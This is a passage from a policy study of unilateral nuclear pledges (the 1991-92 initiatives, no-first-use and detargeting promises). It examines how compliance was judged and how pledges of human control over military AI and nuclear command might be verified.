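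| Tactical weapons on other aircraft | Cancel one planned missile | None | Put them in storage if the United States does too |
| Long-range bombers | End their alert | None | End their alert |
| Long-range land-based missiles | Take those due for elimination off alert; cancel mobile missiles | Take those due for elimination off alert; keep mobile missiles at their bases; build no new types with several warheads | Take 503 off alert; keep rail-mobile missiles at their bases; cancel a small mobile missile |

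Most of Bush's steps did not depend on the Soviet reply. Koch (2018), a former US arms-control official, draws on interviews with people involved and writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that Washington was fully prepared to carry them out alone. The day after Bush's announcement, however, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said that the United States would not keep its forces at a lower level of alert unless Moscow made similar moves, and that it could reverse many of the steps within 24 hours (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Bombers can return to alert in a day, but rebuilding thousands of dismantled warheads would take much longer.

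Gorbachev replied on television on 5 October, eight days after Bush's speech. An American team had landed in Moscow at midday to persuade the Soviet government to respond, and the foreign ministry soon handed the team's leader a copy of Gorbachev's speech. Before replying, Gorbachev had to overcome doubts at home. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recorded that many senior political and military officials suspected the American offer was not genuine.

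Parts of the reply required little of the Soviet Union. Its bombers were not routinely on alert, so ending their alert changed almost nothing. Some of the 503 missiles were already out of action, according to a declassified paper in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (1991). Gorbachev also promised to cut Soviet long-range warheads to 5,000, below the START limit of 6,000, but Koch thinks the country could not have sustained 6,000. The promises to destroy tactical warheads were much more substantial.

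The second round, which dealt only with long-range weapons, began with Bush's State of the Union address on 28 January 1992. Bush ended production of the Peacekeeper missile and of a new submarine warhead, and limited the B-2 bomber to 20 aircraft. He also offered to eliminate the Peacekeepers and cut submarine warheads by about a third if Russia gave up all its land-based missiles with several warheads. This proposal became the START II treaty, which never took effect.

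Boris Yeltsin answered for Russia the next day, since the Soviet Union had dissolved in December. He repeated Gorbachev's main promises but gave fractions where Gorbachev had said "some". Russia would destroy half of its air-defence warheads, half of its air-launched tactical weapons and a third of its naval ones. He also ended production of two types of bomber and said that Russia had halved its missile submarines' patrols. The United States turned down his more ambitious proposals, which included eliminating all long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea and ending submarine patrols.

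### How many warheads went

The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 in December 1994. Koch calls this the largest reduction in so short a time in US nuclear history, and credits the initiatives with most of it. The United States brought home about 1,000 artillery shells and 700 short-range missile warheads from Europe and destroyed them, along with another 400 already at home. It also destroyed about half of its naval tactical weapons and stored the rest.

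The Russian figures are much less certain because Moscow never published how many tactical weapons it had in 1991. Corin cites estimates for both countries by Joshua Handler, a researcher at Princeton University.

| Tactical warheads | 1991 | 2001 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,165 | 1,670 | 5,495 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 15,000 to 21,700 | 3,590 | 11,410 to 18,110 |

On these figures, the two countries together withdrew between about 17,000 and 24,000 weapons. Corin gives a total of perhaps 17,000, while Sokov and Potter put it at 25,000 or more, a difference of 8,000 warheads, which is more than the whole American tactical arsenal of 1991. Even the lowest estimate is remarkable for promises made without a treaty. Still, both countries kept thousands of long-range weapons, according to *When the Nuke Plan Changed* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

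The United States was more open than Russia about its cuts, but its figures were not always consistent. Handler found that the United States had promised to destroy its entire stock of 850 warheads for the Lance missile, but documents released later showed that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997. A Russian analyst who noticed the discrepancy could reasonably have wondered what else was missing from the published figures. American analysts studying Russia did not have access to comparable documents.

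### Why nobody insisted on inspections

Verifying the cuts would have taken longer than Bush thought he could wait. The two governments would have had to agree on how many warheads existed, where they were and how inspectors could identify a real one without learning how it worked. START inspectors could count missiles and bombers, but no treaty gave them access to stores of tactical warheads. Inspections also mattered less to a government that was ready to make its own cuts whatever the other side did.

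Gorbachev had wanted a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, and his October offer included talks on one, according to Sokov and Potter. Sokov was working in the Soviet foreign ministry at the time. The United States was not prepared to negotiate such a treaty, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved. *So Little Time, So Many Weapons, So Much to Do*, an early critique, argued that the Bush administration was avoiding rigorous verification where it was most needed, at the dismantling of Soviet warheads.

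That October, the Los Angeles Times' *Leaders Approve Ways to Verify Arms Cutbacks* reported that the two sides had agreed to discuss their progress. They also agreed to exchange written reports. The early reports were detailed, but Koch writes that the Russian ones became steadily less informative until the exchange stopped. From 1997 the two countries shared percentages through a NATO-Russia council, but this ended in 1999 after NATO's war over Kosovo.

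The two sides also discovered that they meant different things by "central storage", where both had promised to put naval warheads. American officials took it to mean depots far from the ships. For Russia it meant depots under the defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate, some of which stood at naval bases. A Russian warhead could therefore be in central storage a short drive from the submarine that might carry it. Negotiators drafting an inspection agreement would probably have found the problem, since they would have had to say which buildings inspectors could enter. The parties to the Shenzhen understanding could likewise be reading the word "involved" differently without knowing it.

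### American charges and Russian answers

The United States finished withdrawing its weapons in 1992 but did not finish destroying them until 2003, five years later than planned. A Soviet timetable in *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary* set 2000 as the deadline for destroying artillery and tactical missile warheads, and Russia missed it too. In April 2004 Russia told an NPT meeting that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75% and had "almost" kept all its promises. It blamed the delay on limited money and dismantling capacity.

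In October 2004 the Russian foreign ministry called the promises a "goodwill" gesture, not an obligation. In June 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia had not publicly stated the status of four kinds of weapon: artillery shells, mines, air-defence warheads and bombs for land-based naval aircraft. As quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, the department did not claim to have found any of these weapons.

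General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, the head of the 12th Main Directorate, gave Russia's fullest answer in 2007. His figures roughly match what Yeltsin promised.

| Russian tactical weapons | Cut promised by 1992 | Cut reported in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | All | All |
| Air defence | One half | 60% |
| Air force | One half | 50% |
| Navy | One third | 30% |

The naval figure is slightly low, perhaps because the general was rounding or because he mentioned only submarines. He also said that the overall cut of 75% exceeded the 64% Russia had promised. But how many weapons remained after that cut depends on how many tactical weapons the Soviet Union had in 1991. If it had 12,000, the lowest estimate the Arms Control Association cites, 3,000 would remain. If it had 21,700, about 5,400 would remain. Even if the 75% figure was accurate, Washington could have been unsure about the existence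 of some 2,400 warheads.

Sokov and Potter conclude that Russia most likely completed its cuts two or three years after declaring itself no longer bound by them. If they are right, a government's statements about its own pledge can be a poor guide to whether it is keeping it. Russia may have made the declaration to keep its options open, and Koch reports that many Russian officials see the initiatives as a reminder of their country's weakness. In 2018 the foreign ministry reversed itself and said the initiatives "remain fully relevant for us today".

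The dispute also made it harder to repeat the reciprocal cuts. When the US Senate approved the New START treaty in December 2010, it required the president to seek negotiations on a verifiable agreement covering tactical nuclear weapons. Koch reads this as a warning that the Senate would oppose new pledges without inspections.

### Where the promises stand in 2026

The United States has no ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, and in 2010 it decided to retire its stored naval cruise missiles. In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed replacing them with a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines. The Biden administration tried to cancel it, but Congress continued the programme and told the Pentagon to have the missile ready by 2034. Bush's promise applied to deployment in "normal circumstances", so developing the missile doesn't break it, but sending the missile on routine patrols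 aboard attack submarines would.

Belarus had returned all its Soviet tactical nuclear weapons to Russia by mid-1992. In March 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station such weapons there again, and that June he said the first warheads had arrived. Satellite images show new fences and other work at a Belarusian depot, but cannot show what is inside.

Gorbachev and Yeltsin did not promise to keep Russian weapons out of Belarus, so stationing bombs there would not break their pledges. Nuclear warheads for the short-range Iskander missile would conflict with Gorbachev's promise to destroy all nuclear warheads for short-range missiles. Russia says that Belarus's Iskanders can carry such warheads. It could argue that the promise covered only the warheads that existed in 1991, but this reading would defeat the purpose of eliminating them. Russia also points to the American bombs still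 stationed in Europe, which the initiatives did not cover.

The main lasting effect of the promises is that neither country has rebuilt its stock of tactical nuclear weapons. Both still have far fewer than in 1991, even though relations have become hostile and neither sends the other reports. Destroying warheads makes a promise more durable because a government that changes its mind has to spend years and a great deal of money replacing them.

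### Why the cuts succeeded

Warm relations helped the two governments act quickly. Moscow and Washington had worked together against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and Bush had known Gorbachev since 1985. Sokov and Potter argue that the initiatives would have been impossible a few years earlier or later. By the mid-1990s Russia had come to value tactical nuclear weapons to offset stronger conventional forces, much as NATO had during the Cold War. But warm relations don't explain why the reductions lasted after those relations had cooled.

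Both governments also needed money. The US budget deficit had reached $200 billion, and Bush asked whether military changes could save money. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Soviet leaders also considered scrapping all their nuclear bombers, which would have saved more, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused.

By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had largely finished modernising their nuclear forces, whereas in 1985 the United States was in the middle of a build-up. Bidgood and Revill are unsure how much this influenced the decisions of 1991, but they suggest more generally that unilateral steps work better once development of a weapon has levelled off. This is discouraging for pledges about drones and military AI, which governments are developing rapidly.

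The best explanation for the cuts is that the armed forces were willing to give up many of the weapons. A study by the American Joint Staff had found nuclear artillery expensive, prone to trouble and largely obsolete because conventional weapons had become so accurate. The Senate had voted that September against funding three of the missile programmes that Bush cancelled. Bush also took up some proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016). The Soviet military had already withdrawn its tactical weapons from Germany, Eastern Europe and the Baltic states, according to a Soviet specialist cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Vows Response to Arms Cuts*.

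Each side kept the weapons it valued most. The United States kept its bombs in Europe, and the same Soviet specialist doubted that Moscow would give up its big land-based missiles, which he called the strongest part of its arsenal. Nixon had made a similar choice in 1969, when he gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones.

Sceptics go further and say the promises changed nothing. The Russian legislator Alexei Arbatov said in 1999 that the weapons Moscow had promised to dismantle would have become obsolete and been removed anyway. He may be right about many of them, but the promises probably affected the timing of the cuts and events outside Russia. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had to hand over thousands of weapons within months. Koch argues the three countries would have been more reluctant if the weapons had simply enlarged Russia's arsenal. Russia's promise to destroy many of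 them, matched by an American one, made the transfer easier to accept.

All the American officials Koch interviewed considered the initiatives a success despite their doubts about Russian compliance. They had expected less from Moscow, and the United States had been willing to make its own cuts regardless. A pledge of human control over nuclear launch could succeed in the same way, even if a rival did not fully match it.

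### Russia's later offers

Russia has since proposed limits of its own, in much worse conditions. In February 2019 the United States announced its withdrawal from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Putin said the next day that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there.

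In the American view, Russia had already done what it was promising not to do. Russia denied this and had shown the disputed missile to foreign representatives that January, but a missile's exterior doesn't reveal its range. In 2020 Putin offered mutual inspections, which would have been more useful. The United States showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022. It also wanted such missiles for Asia, because China had a large force of them and had never been bound by the treaty, so a joint halt would have disadvantaged the United States more than Russia.

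Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025, after firing an intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024. It deployed the weapon in Belarus in December 2025. In an annex to the study by Bidgood and Revill, the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich argues that Russia deployed no significant number of such missiles between 2019 and mid-2025 and that the moratorium somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. He acknowledges that Russia may instead have lacked the industrial capacity to build them. A rival would have had trouble telling whether Russia was choosing not to deploy the missiles or was unable to build them.

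In September 2025 Putin made a second offer, to keep to the limits of New START for a year after the treaty expired in February 2026 if the United States did the same. The treaty allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The offer did not include inspections, which had stopped in 2020, three years before Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Satellite images can show how many missile silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries, and both countries have missiles that could carry more than they do now.

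Stefanovich wrote in March 2026 that both sides seemed to be informally observing the New START limits to some extent. The year that Putin offered ends in February 2027. Neither side had to dismantle anything to observe the limits, and both keep the missiles and spare warheads they would need to exceed them. The 1991 pledges were harder to reverse because a government that kept its promise ended up with fewer weapons.

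## Promises of no first use and of detargeting missiles

A state can promise never to use nuclear weapons first, or to stop aiming its missiles at a rival (detargeting), and still keep every warhead it has. These promises are the closest precedents for pledges of human control because outsiders cannot see a decision that leaders have yet to make or a setting in a missile's computer.

China promised no first use on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, and has repeated the promise since. The Soviet Union made a similar promise in 1982, which Russia dropped in 1993.

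### What the East German files show

The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev pledged in a message to the UN General Assembly in June 1982 that his country would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union declared that the pledge would take effect at once, whether or not other nuclear powers matched it.

The promise of no first use suited Moscow, whose generals thought that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could win a war in Europe with conventional forces. NATO feared they were right and wanted to be able to stop an invasion with nuclear weapons, so it always rejected Soviet proposals for such pledges (Erlanger, 1998, *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles*).

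After Germany reunified in 1990, its defence ministry acquired about 25,000 documents from the East German army. The ministry's report, which the Cold War International History Project (1992) published in English, describes a 1980 exercise in which one group of Warsaw Pact armies had about 840 tactical nuclear weapons. Soviet, Polish and East German commanders each had to explain how they would fight a nuclear war. Many exercises treated nuclear use as either a surprise first strike or a response. Boll (1994), in *By Blood, Not Ballots*, adds that planners had already selected targets deep behind NATO's front line.

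Much of this evidence predates the pledge. The National Security Archive's *Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show* (2005) describes plans to use nuclear weapons first, but the documents it cites for them date from 1977 and 1978.

The later files are harder to interpret. In 1983, after an exercise that rehearsed reaching the French border in about two weeks, the Pact's commander, Marshal Viktor Kulikov, said that a future war would involve "the entire arsenal of weapons of mass destruction". He did not say which side would use them first. The German ministry found no operational plans for nuclear use in the exercise papers from then until 1988. The pledge may have changed what the armies practised, or the plans may have been lost, since the Pact routinely destroyed its exercise papers. In 1989, with the pledge still in force, a staff exercise simulated 76 nuclear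 weapons devastating border areas of northern West Germany.

Former Soviet officers gave a different account to a Pentagon contractor as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the interviews in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. The officers insisted that their country had never intended to start a nuclear war and had followed a policy of no first use since the mid-1970s. The contractor thought people who saw a first-strike policy in the East German files had confused it with pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who is already preparing to launch. According to the interviews, Brezhnev had renounced even pre-emption in 1980.

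The distinction is useful for judging Soviet motives but does little to defend the pledge. A commander who fires because he believes NATO is about to fire has still used nuclear weapons first, and he may be mistaken. The East German army gave its own officers false grounds for such a belief. Its intelligence staff knew roughly how strong NATO was, but its planners invented extra divisions to make a NATO attack on Berlin look possible. Faulty warning software could similarly raise a false alarm that leads a state to break a promise it sincerely meant to keep.

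The files contain nothing on how Soviet leaders would have decided to use nuclear weapons, which was the subject of the pledge. The officers' recollections fill some of the gap, but the officers had an obvious interest in presenting their side as defensive. Historians still cannot be sure whether Moscow would have kept its word, and its Cold War rivals had far less evidence.

In November 1993, a senior Russian official announced that Russia might use nuclear weapons to repel a non-nuclear attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Discards Soviet Legacy of No First Use of A-Weapons* (1993). The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia Drops No-First-Use Pledge on Its Nuclear Weapons* reported that the new doctrine exempted countries that had signed the NPT. Russian observers saw this as pressure on Ukraine, which had not yet fully given up its Soviet weapons.

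The Los Angeles Times editorial *New Hot Air After Old?* called Brezhnev's promise "no more than hot air" and linked Russia's decision to drop it to the decline of the country's conventional forces. The second point is more convincing. Whether or not Brezhnev was sincere, his promise required little sacrifice while Soviet armies were strong, and Russia abandoned it within two years of losing that advantage. Russia still accepted a narrower promise in 1994, when it signed a joint statement with China on no first use and detargeting. The Federation of American Scientists lists the statement among that year's agreements.

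### Why China's pledge divides opinion

China is the only nuclear-armed state with an unconditional policy of no first use, according to *China and the International Debate on No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Zhao, 2021). India's policy makes an exception for chemical and biological attacks. China restated its pledge in its November 2025 white paper, as *China's Nuclear Thinking* (Singh, 2026) notes. A defence ministry spokesperson repeated the pledge in June 2026, according to *China Defends Nuclear Policy Amid Scrutiny of Arsenal Expansion* (Mahmud, 2026).

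China's sixty-two years of consistency on no first use are impressive, but they are limited evidence that it would keep the promise under pressure. The promise would be hardest to keep if China were losing a major war, perhaps over Taiwan, and it has not faced that situation.

American officials have long regarded such pledges as meaningless because nobody can verify them. Admiral Charles Richard, then commander of US nuclear forces, told senators in February 2020 that he could "drive a truck through" China's no-first-use policy. The Pentagon's reports on the Chinese military have also described ambiguity about when the policy would apply.

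Scholars who take the pledge more seriously point to China's nuclear forces and how its troops train. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel argued in 2015 that these forces fitted a strategy of retaliation and that China was unlikely to abandon no first use. For decades its arsenal was far too small to disarm the United States. The analyst Mark Stokes described in 2010 how China kept most of its warheads in a central depot in the Qinling mountains, away from the missiles. A Chinese military textbook from 2004 taught missile units to shelter from a nuclear attack and then strike back.

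Storing warheads separately from missiles is good evidence that a no-first-use pledge is sincere, because it would hamper a state that planned to strike first. Crews would have to move the warheads by road or rail and fit them to the missiles, which could take hours or days and might alert an enemy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of sincere states would store their warheads this way, but only 20% of insincere ones would. A rival that was 50% sure of China's sincerity could then raise its estimate to about 82%.

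This evidence has weakened as China's forces have changed. In 2021 independent researchers studying satellite images found about 300 new missile silos in China's northern deserts. In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. The arsenal may pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*.

Satellite images of a missile silo don't show what it is for. China may want to be able to launch on warning, which would be consistent with its no-first-use pledge if the incoming attack were nuclear. But a missile that is ready to retaliate within minutes is also ready to strike first. Suppose 60% of states that made the pledge sincerely would keep missiles this ready, and 90% of insincere ones would. A rival that saw such missiles would then lower its estimate of the chance that the pledge was sincere from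 50% to 40%.

An all-out Chinese first strike remains implausible, since many American submarines would survive it. Cheng (2026), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, also thinks China probably does not aim to match the American arsenal. Limited first use is a more serious concern. Mount (2024) asks whether, given the dramatic changes in its forces, China still believes that nuclear weapons cannot help manage escalation in a limited war. Zhao (2022), in *Implications of Russia's Nuclear Signaling During the Ukraine War*, warns that lessons China may have learned from Russia's implicit nuclear threats could make its no-first-use pledge more ambiguous in a conflict over Taiwan.

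Private assurances may not resolve these doubts. According to Zhao, as reported by Semafor, many top Chinese officials and experts do not know their own government's nuclear strategy. A Chinese diplomat could therefore honestly give an assurance that turned out to be wrong.

### Questions for Beijing

In July 2024 China proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT promise each other no first use, by treaty or joint statement. Alberque, in *China and No First Use*, considers the proposal less reasonable than it sounds. It would also leave out India, which has fought China and has nuclear weapons.

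In a 2026 annex to the study by Bidgood and Revill, Zhao suggests testing the idea of a no-first-use pledge rather than dismissing it. He would ask Beijing how a pledge should prohibit threats of first use, and how it would distinguish between using a nuclear weapon, testing one and firing a demonstration shot in a crisis. He would also ask how China would answer its neighbours' fear that an American pledge could embolden it to attack US allies with conventional forces.

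The question about threats is particularly useful because a state can exploit its nuclear weapons without firing them. The 2004 textbook also discussed threatening nuclear use to deter conventional attacks on targets such as nuclear power stations. If China said its pledge forbids such threats, making one would publicly break the promise before any missile was launched. If China said the pledge allows them, the United States would know that the pledge is narrower than it sounds. A demonstration shot over the sea raises a similar problem, since China could call it a test.

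American allies such as Japan might feel less safe if the United States ruled out using nuclear weapons first, even if they fully believed China's own pledge. Washington would therefore have reason to refuse a joint promise even if compliance could be verified.

Zhao compares his approach with Reagan's response to the Soviet test moratorium. Reagan declined to join but proposed joint work on measuring explosions. Unlike explosions, Chinese answers about first use could not be measured. They would still be only statements, though more specific ones that China would find harder to reinterpret later.

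### What changed inside the missiles

On 14 January 1994 in Moscow, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May neither of their countries would aim its long-range missiles at any country. The official text, in the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), says that the two countries would no longer operate nuclear forces "day-to-day, in a manner that presumes they are adversaries".

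A long-range missile's computer can store several targets or sets of targets. American missiles on alert had normally been set to a target from the war plans. The White House (1994) explained that the Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper missiles would no longer hold targeting information. The older Minuteman III needed a constant reference to keep its guidance aligned, so technicians would set it to areas of ocean. Russia told the United States that its own measures were comparable.

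Both countries could quickly reverse these changes. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that this would take "seconds to minutes". In January 1995 General Igor Sergeyev, who commanded Russia's land-based missiles, told CBS that he could retarget and launch most of them within minutes from his war room. A Russian admiral said it would take an hour for missiles on submarines at sea (Waller, 1997, *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative*). A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so a few minutes of retargeting would hardly slow an attack.

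In the US Defense Department's *Defense Department Report* (1994), a Pentagon spokeswoman acknowledged that nobody could "actively" verify that missiles had been detargeted. An inspector would have had to read the guidance computer of a working missile, which neither military would have allowed. Even then, a crew could have restored the old target soon after the inspector left.

Supporters mainly valued the agreement as a symbol of better relations. They also argued that a missile launched by accident would land in the ocean rather than on a city. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort* accepted that this made an accidental nuclear war less likely, at a time when Americans feared that Russia's government might lose control of a weapon.

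Bruce Blair, the analyst who described Perimeter, disputed even this benefit. According to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997), he believed that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically revert to its previous target. If he was right, the agreement protected Americans much less than they had been told. It also gave no protection against a deliberate launch in response to a false alarm, because the crew would restore the targets first. Such a false alarm occurred in January 1995, when the Russian military briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American attack and Yeltsin had to consider how to respond.

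Although nobody could check whether the promise was being kept, American politicians often presented it as fact, including in campaign speeches. Waller, a critic of the Clinton administration, counted 147 occasions by the end of 1996 on which senior officials told the public that no Russian missiles were aimed at the United States. Clinton said so on television the day after the Norwegian rocket incident. On at least 33 of the 147 occasions, Clinton or Vice President Al Gore claimed that no nuclear missiles at all were aimed at Americans, although China had refused to detarget its own.

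### The agreement with China

China at first would agree to detargeting only with a mutual promise of no first use, and a deal failed over this before the October 1997 summit in Washington. China later dropped this condition. At a summit in Beijing in June 1998, Clinton and President Jiang Zemin announced that the two countries would not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other, according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). Clinton said that the American position on first use had not changed.

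Jiang said the detargeting agreement showed the world that the two countries were "partners, not adversaries", according to CBS News' *Highlights Of U.S.-China Summit*. Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* reports Clinton's claim that it would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch. Clinton was wrong, because detargeting changes where a missile lands but does not affect whether it launches.

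It is unclear what the United States changed in 1998. Its missiles had supposedly been aimed at no country since May 1994, yet two weeks before the Beijing summit Erlanger reported that it had many more missiles aimed at China than the roughly 13 China had aimed at the United States. He may have meant targets in the war plans, which detargeting did not change. A Chinese missile whose warhead was in a distant depot posed little immediate danger, whatever target was set in its computer.

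### Settings and visible forces

In Paris in May 1997, Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles targeted at NATO countries. His aides quickly explained that he had meant only that Russia would stop targeting those countries. Removing the warheads would have been a stronger promise. It would have taken crews and vehicles a long time, and the missiles would have been useless until the warheads were put back.

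| Restraint | What the state would have to change to end it | Likely time needed | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detargeting | Data in a missile's computer | Seconds to an hour | Nothing |
| Warheads stored apart from missiles | The warheads' location | Hours or days | Depots, vehicles and crews |
| A person must approve an AI system's action, on a system built to act alone | A software setting or an instruction to the crew | Possibly minutes | Probably nothing |
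| The same rule, on a system with no link to the weapons | Equipment, software and training | Months or years | Perhaps contracts, tests and new units |

Changing an AI system's authority to act is most like changing a missile's target when the system can already fire by itself. A drone that waits for human approval may need only a different setting to fire without it, just as a Phalanx crew can switch its gun to automatic. The comparison is weaker for a nuclear command post. If the warning software has no connection to the launch equipment, a government would have to build and test one before it could remove the officers. Removing them would also risk an accidental war, whereas restoring a missile's old target carries little danger for the state that does it.

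A rival cannot see the software behind a pledge of human control, but force posture, meaning the kinds of weapons a state has and how it bases and operates them, can help the rival judge the pledge. Submarines that can survive an attack leave people time to check a warning, while vulnerable silos give a state more reason to automate the assessment. China's new silos therefore weaken the evidence for its pledges of no first use and human control. They make a first strike easier to prepare, and if China plans to launch their missiles on warning, its officers will have less time to question what their software shows them.

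## How human control could be checked, and proposals for firmer pledges

A rival can infer something about human control from a state's silos and submarines, but checking the pledge itself is much harder because the same weapon or command system can run with or without a person deciding. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, pointed out that making a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a switch in its software. An army could send the change to a thousand drones in minutes and reverse it before an inspector arrived. Saltini sees the same problem in nuclear command, where she finds no simple way to verify a promise that people would have the final say, even if every nuclear power recognised by the NPT made it.

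### Transparency against security

Inspections are the usual remedy for such doubts. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom accept them. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but they also show the inspecting state other things, such as where a base is vulnerable. A state will refuse inspections that would leave it much weaker in a war, and sometimes no inspection is both thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

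Their model gives the condition under which a state that lets nobody in will still keep an agreement. Leaving out the discount for future gains, it is:

(s + d(1 − s)) × V ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance that a secret build-up succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the rival's spies and satellites detect one that has not yet succeeded. V is what the state would lose if the agreement collapsed, G is its gain from a successful build-up, and c is what the build-up costs.

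Suppose, for illustration, that s is 10%, V is 20, G is 80 and c is 1. The right side, the temptation to cheat, is then 7. If d is 20%, the left side is 5.6, so the state cheats. If inspectors raised d to 50%, the left side would be 11 and the state would comply. But the same inspectors might learn how to destroy the state's forces, and the state could then be safer with no agreement. In the model, everybody learns at once when a build-up has succeeded. A state that had automated its decisions could hide the change, so its rival would depend even more on d.

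Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of those years limited only large warships, which spies could monitor. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. During the Cold War, most agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union covered weapons that each could monitor from outside.

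The trade-off is probably severe for human control. To check whether a drone could fire by itself, an inspector would have to study its software, which would also reveal what it misclassifies as a tank. The inspector's army could then build better decoys. Similarly, the code in a nuclear warning centre could show a rival how to avoid setting off an alarm.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classified 24 military technologies. They found hardly any agreements on technologies that look the same in civilian and military use and are widespread in both a country's armed forces and its economy. They call this the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. They suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities, although a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Human control is a kind of behaviour, but it is unusually hard to observe.

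### Inspecting weapons and control stations

Inspectors could count control stations, examine radio links and compare the number of operators with the number of drones. A force with 500 drones and five consoles cannot have a person approve every attack in a large battle. A force with 500 consoles could, but it might leave them unstaffed. Inspectors can therefore show that a state is unable to keep its promise more easily than they can show that a state is keeping it.

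Missing hardware is better evidence of human control. A drone with too little computing power to recognise a vehicle cannot choose one to attack, and an inspector could confirm this limit by examining the drone's circuit boards. However, armies have good reason to want a more powerful chip, because terminal guidance also needs one.

In nuclear command, the equivalent would be an air gap between the launch system and the software used for warning and advice, so that no data can pass directly between them. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) recommends this. Inspectors could check the gap by tracing the cables, but nuclear states would be very unlikely to let foreigners do so in their command posts. An air gap also would not stop an officer from following whatever the software recommends.

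Software is the hardest thing to inspect. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare it with missiles under the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI systems. Researchers are learning to reverse-engineer neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods cannot yet produce conclusive evidence that AI experts would generally accept. Gubrud and Altmann consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option.

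### Demonstrations and exercises

A state could invite its rival to watch an exercise in which officers receive warnings, question them and decide what to do. This would show that the state still trains people for the job, since a state that had stopped would struggle to stage a convincing exercise. It would not show what the officers do when foreign observers are absent.

Visitors would learn more if they controlled part of the test. Suppose they secretly fed the software false data in ten of 40 practice alarms. A crew that accepted all ten would have only nominal control, while one that rejected nine would have shown that it could overrule the software, at least on that day and with that much time. But the host would also have shown its rival which false data the software fails to detect.

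Patton and Podvig say that a convincing demonstration needs a clearly stated obligation, a formal procedure and evidence that outsiders can collect themselves. In one of their examples, a state places barriers outside a nuclear weapons store, and commercial satellite images show whether anyone has moved them to take weapons out. They apply their method to missiles, warheads and satellites, not to AI.

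A state could meet the first two conditions for human control by publishing which decisions its officers make and how. It could meet the third only indirectly, for example by storing its warheads apart from its missiles. Separate storage would be good evidence that software could not start a nuclear war by itself, but it would not help show that a state was keeping a promise about drones.

### Spies, defectors and whistleblowers

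Gubrud and Altmann think that intelligence services have a good chance of noticing a large programme. A powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing while it operates by itself, and an army that skipped the tests would risk attacking its own troops. Satellites and intercepted signals might reveal a swarm manoeuvring for hours without receiving any commands. But this would show only that the state was developing the ability to remove people from the decision, and most current pledges allow states to develop that ability.

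A defector could report things satellites cannot detect, such as an order to approve every AI recommendation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their methods for verifying rules on large AI projects, partly because these need no complex new technology. They caution that whistleblowing works only if enough people know about the violation and some are willing to report it.

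A breach is more likely to be revealed when more people know of it. If each person who knows has a 1 in 2,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that somebody does so that year is about 63% when 2,000 people know and about 2.5% when 50 know. Removing officers from a decision might involve only a few dozen programmers and commanders. The chance may be even lower in a closed state, as the secrecy of the Soviet biological programme showed.

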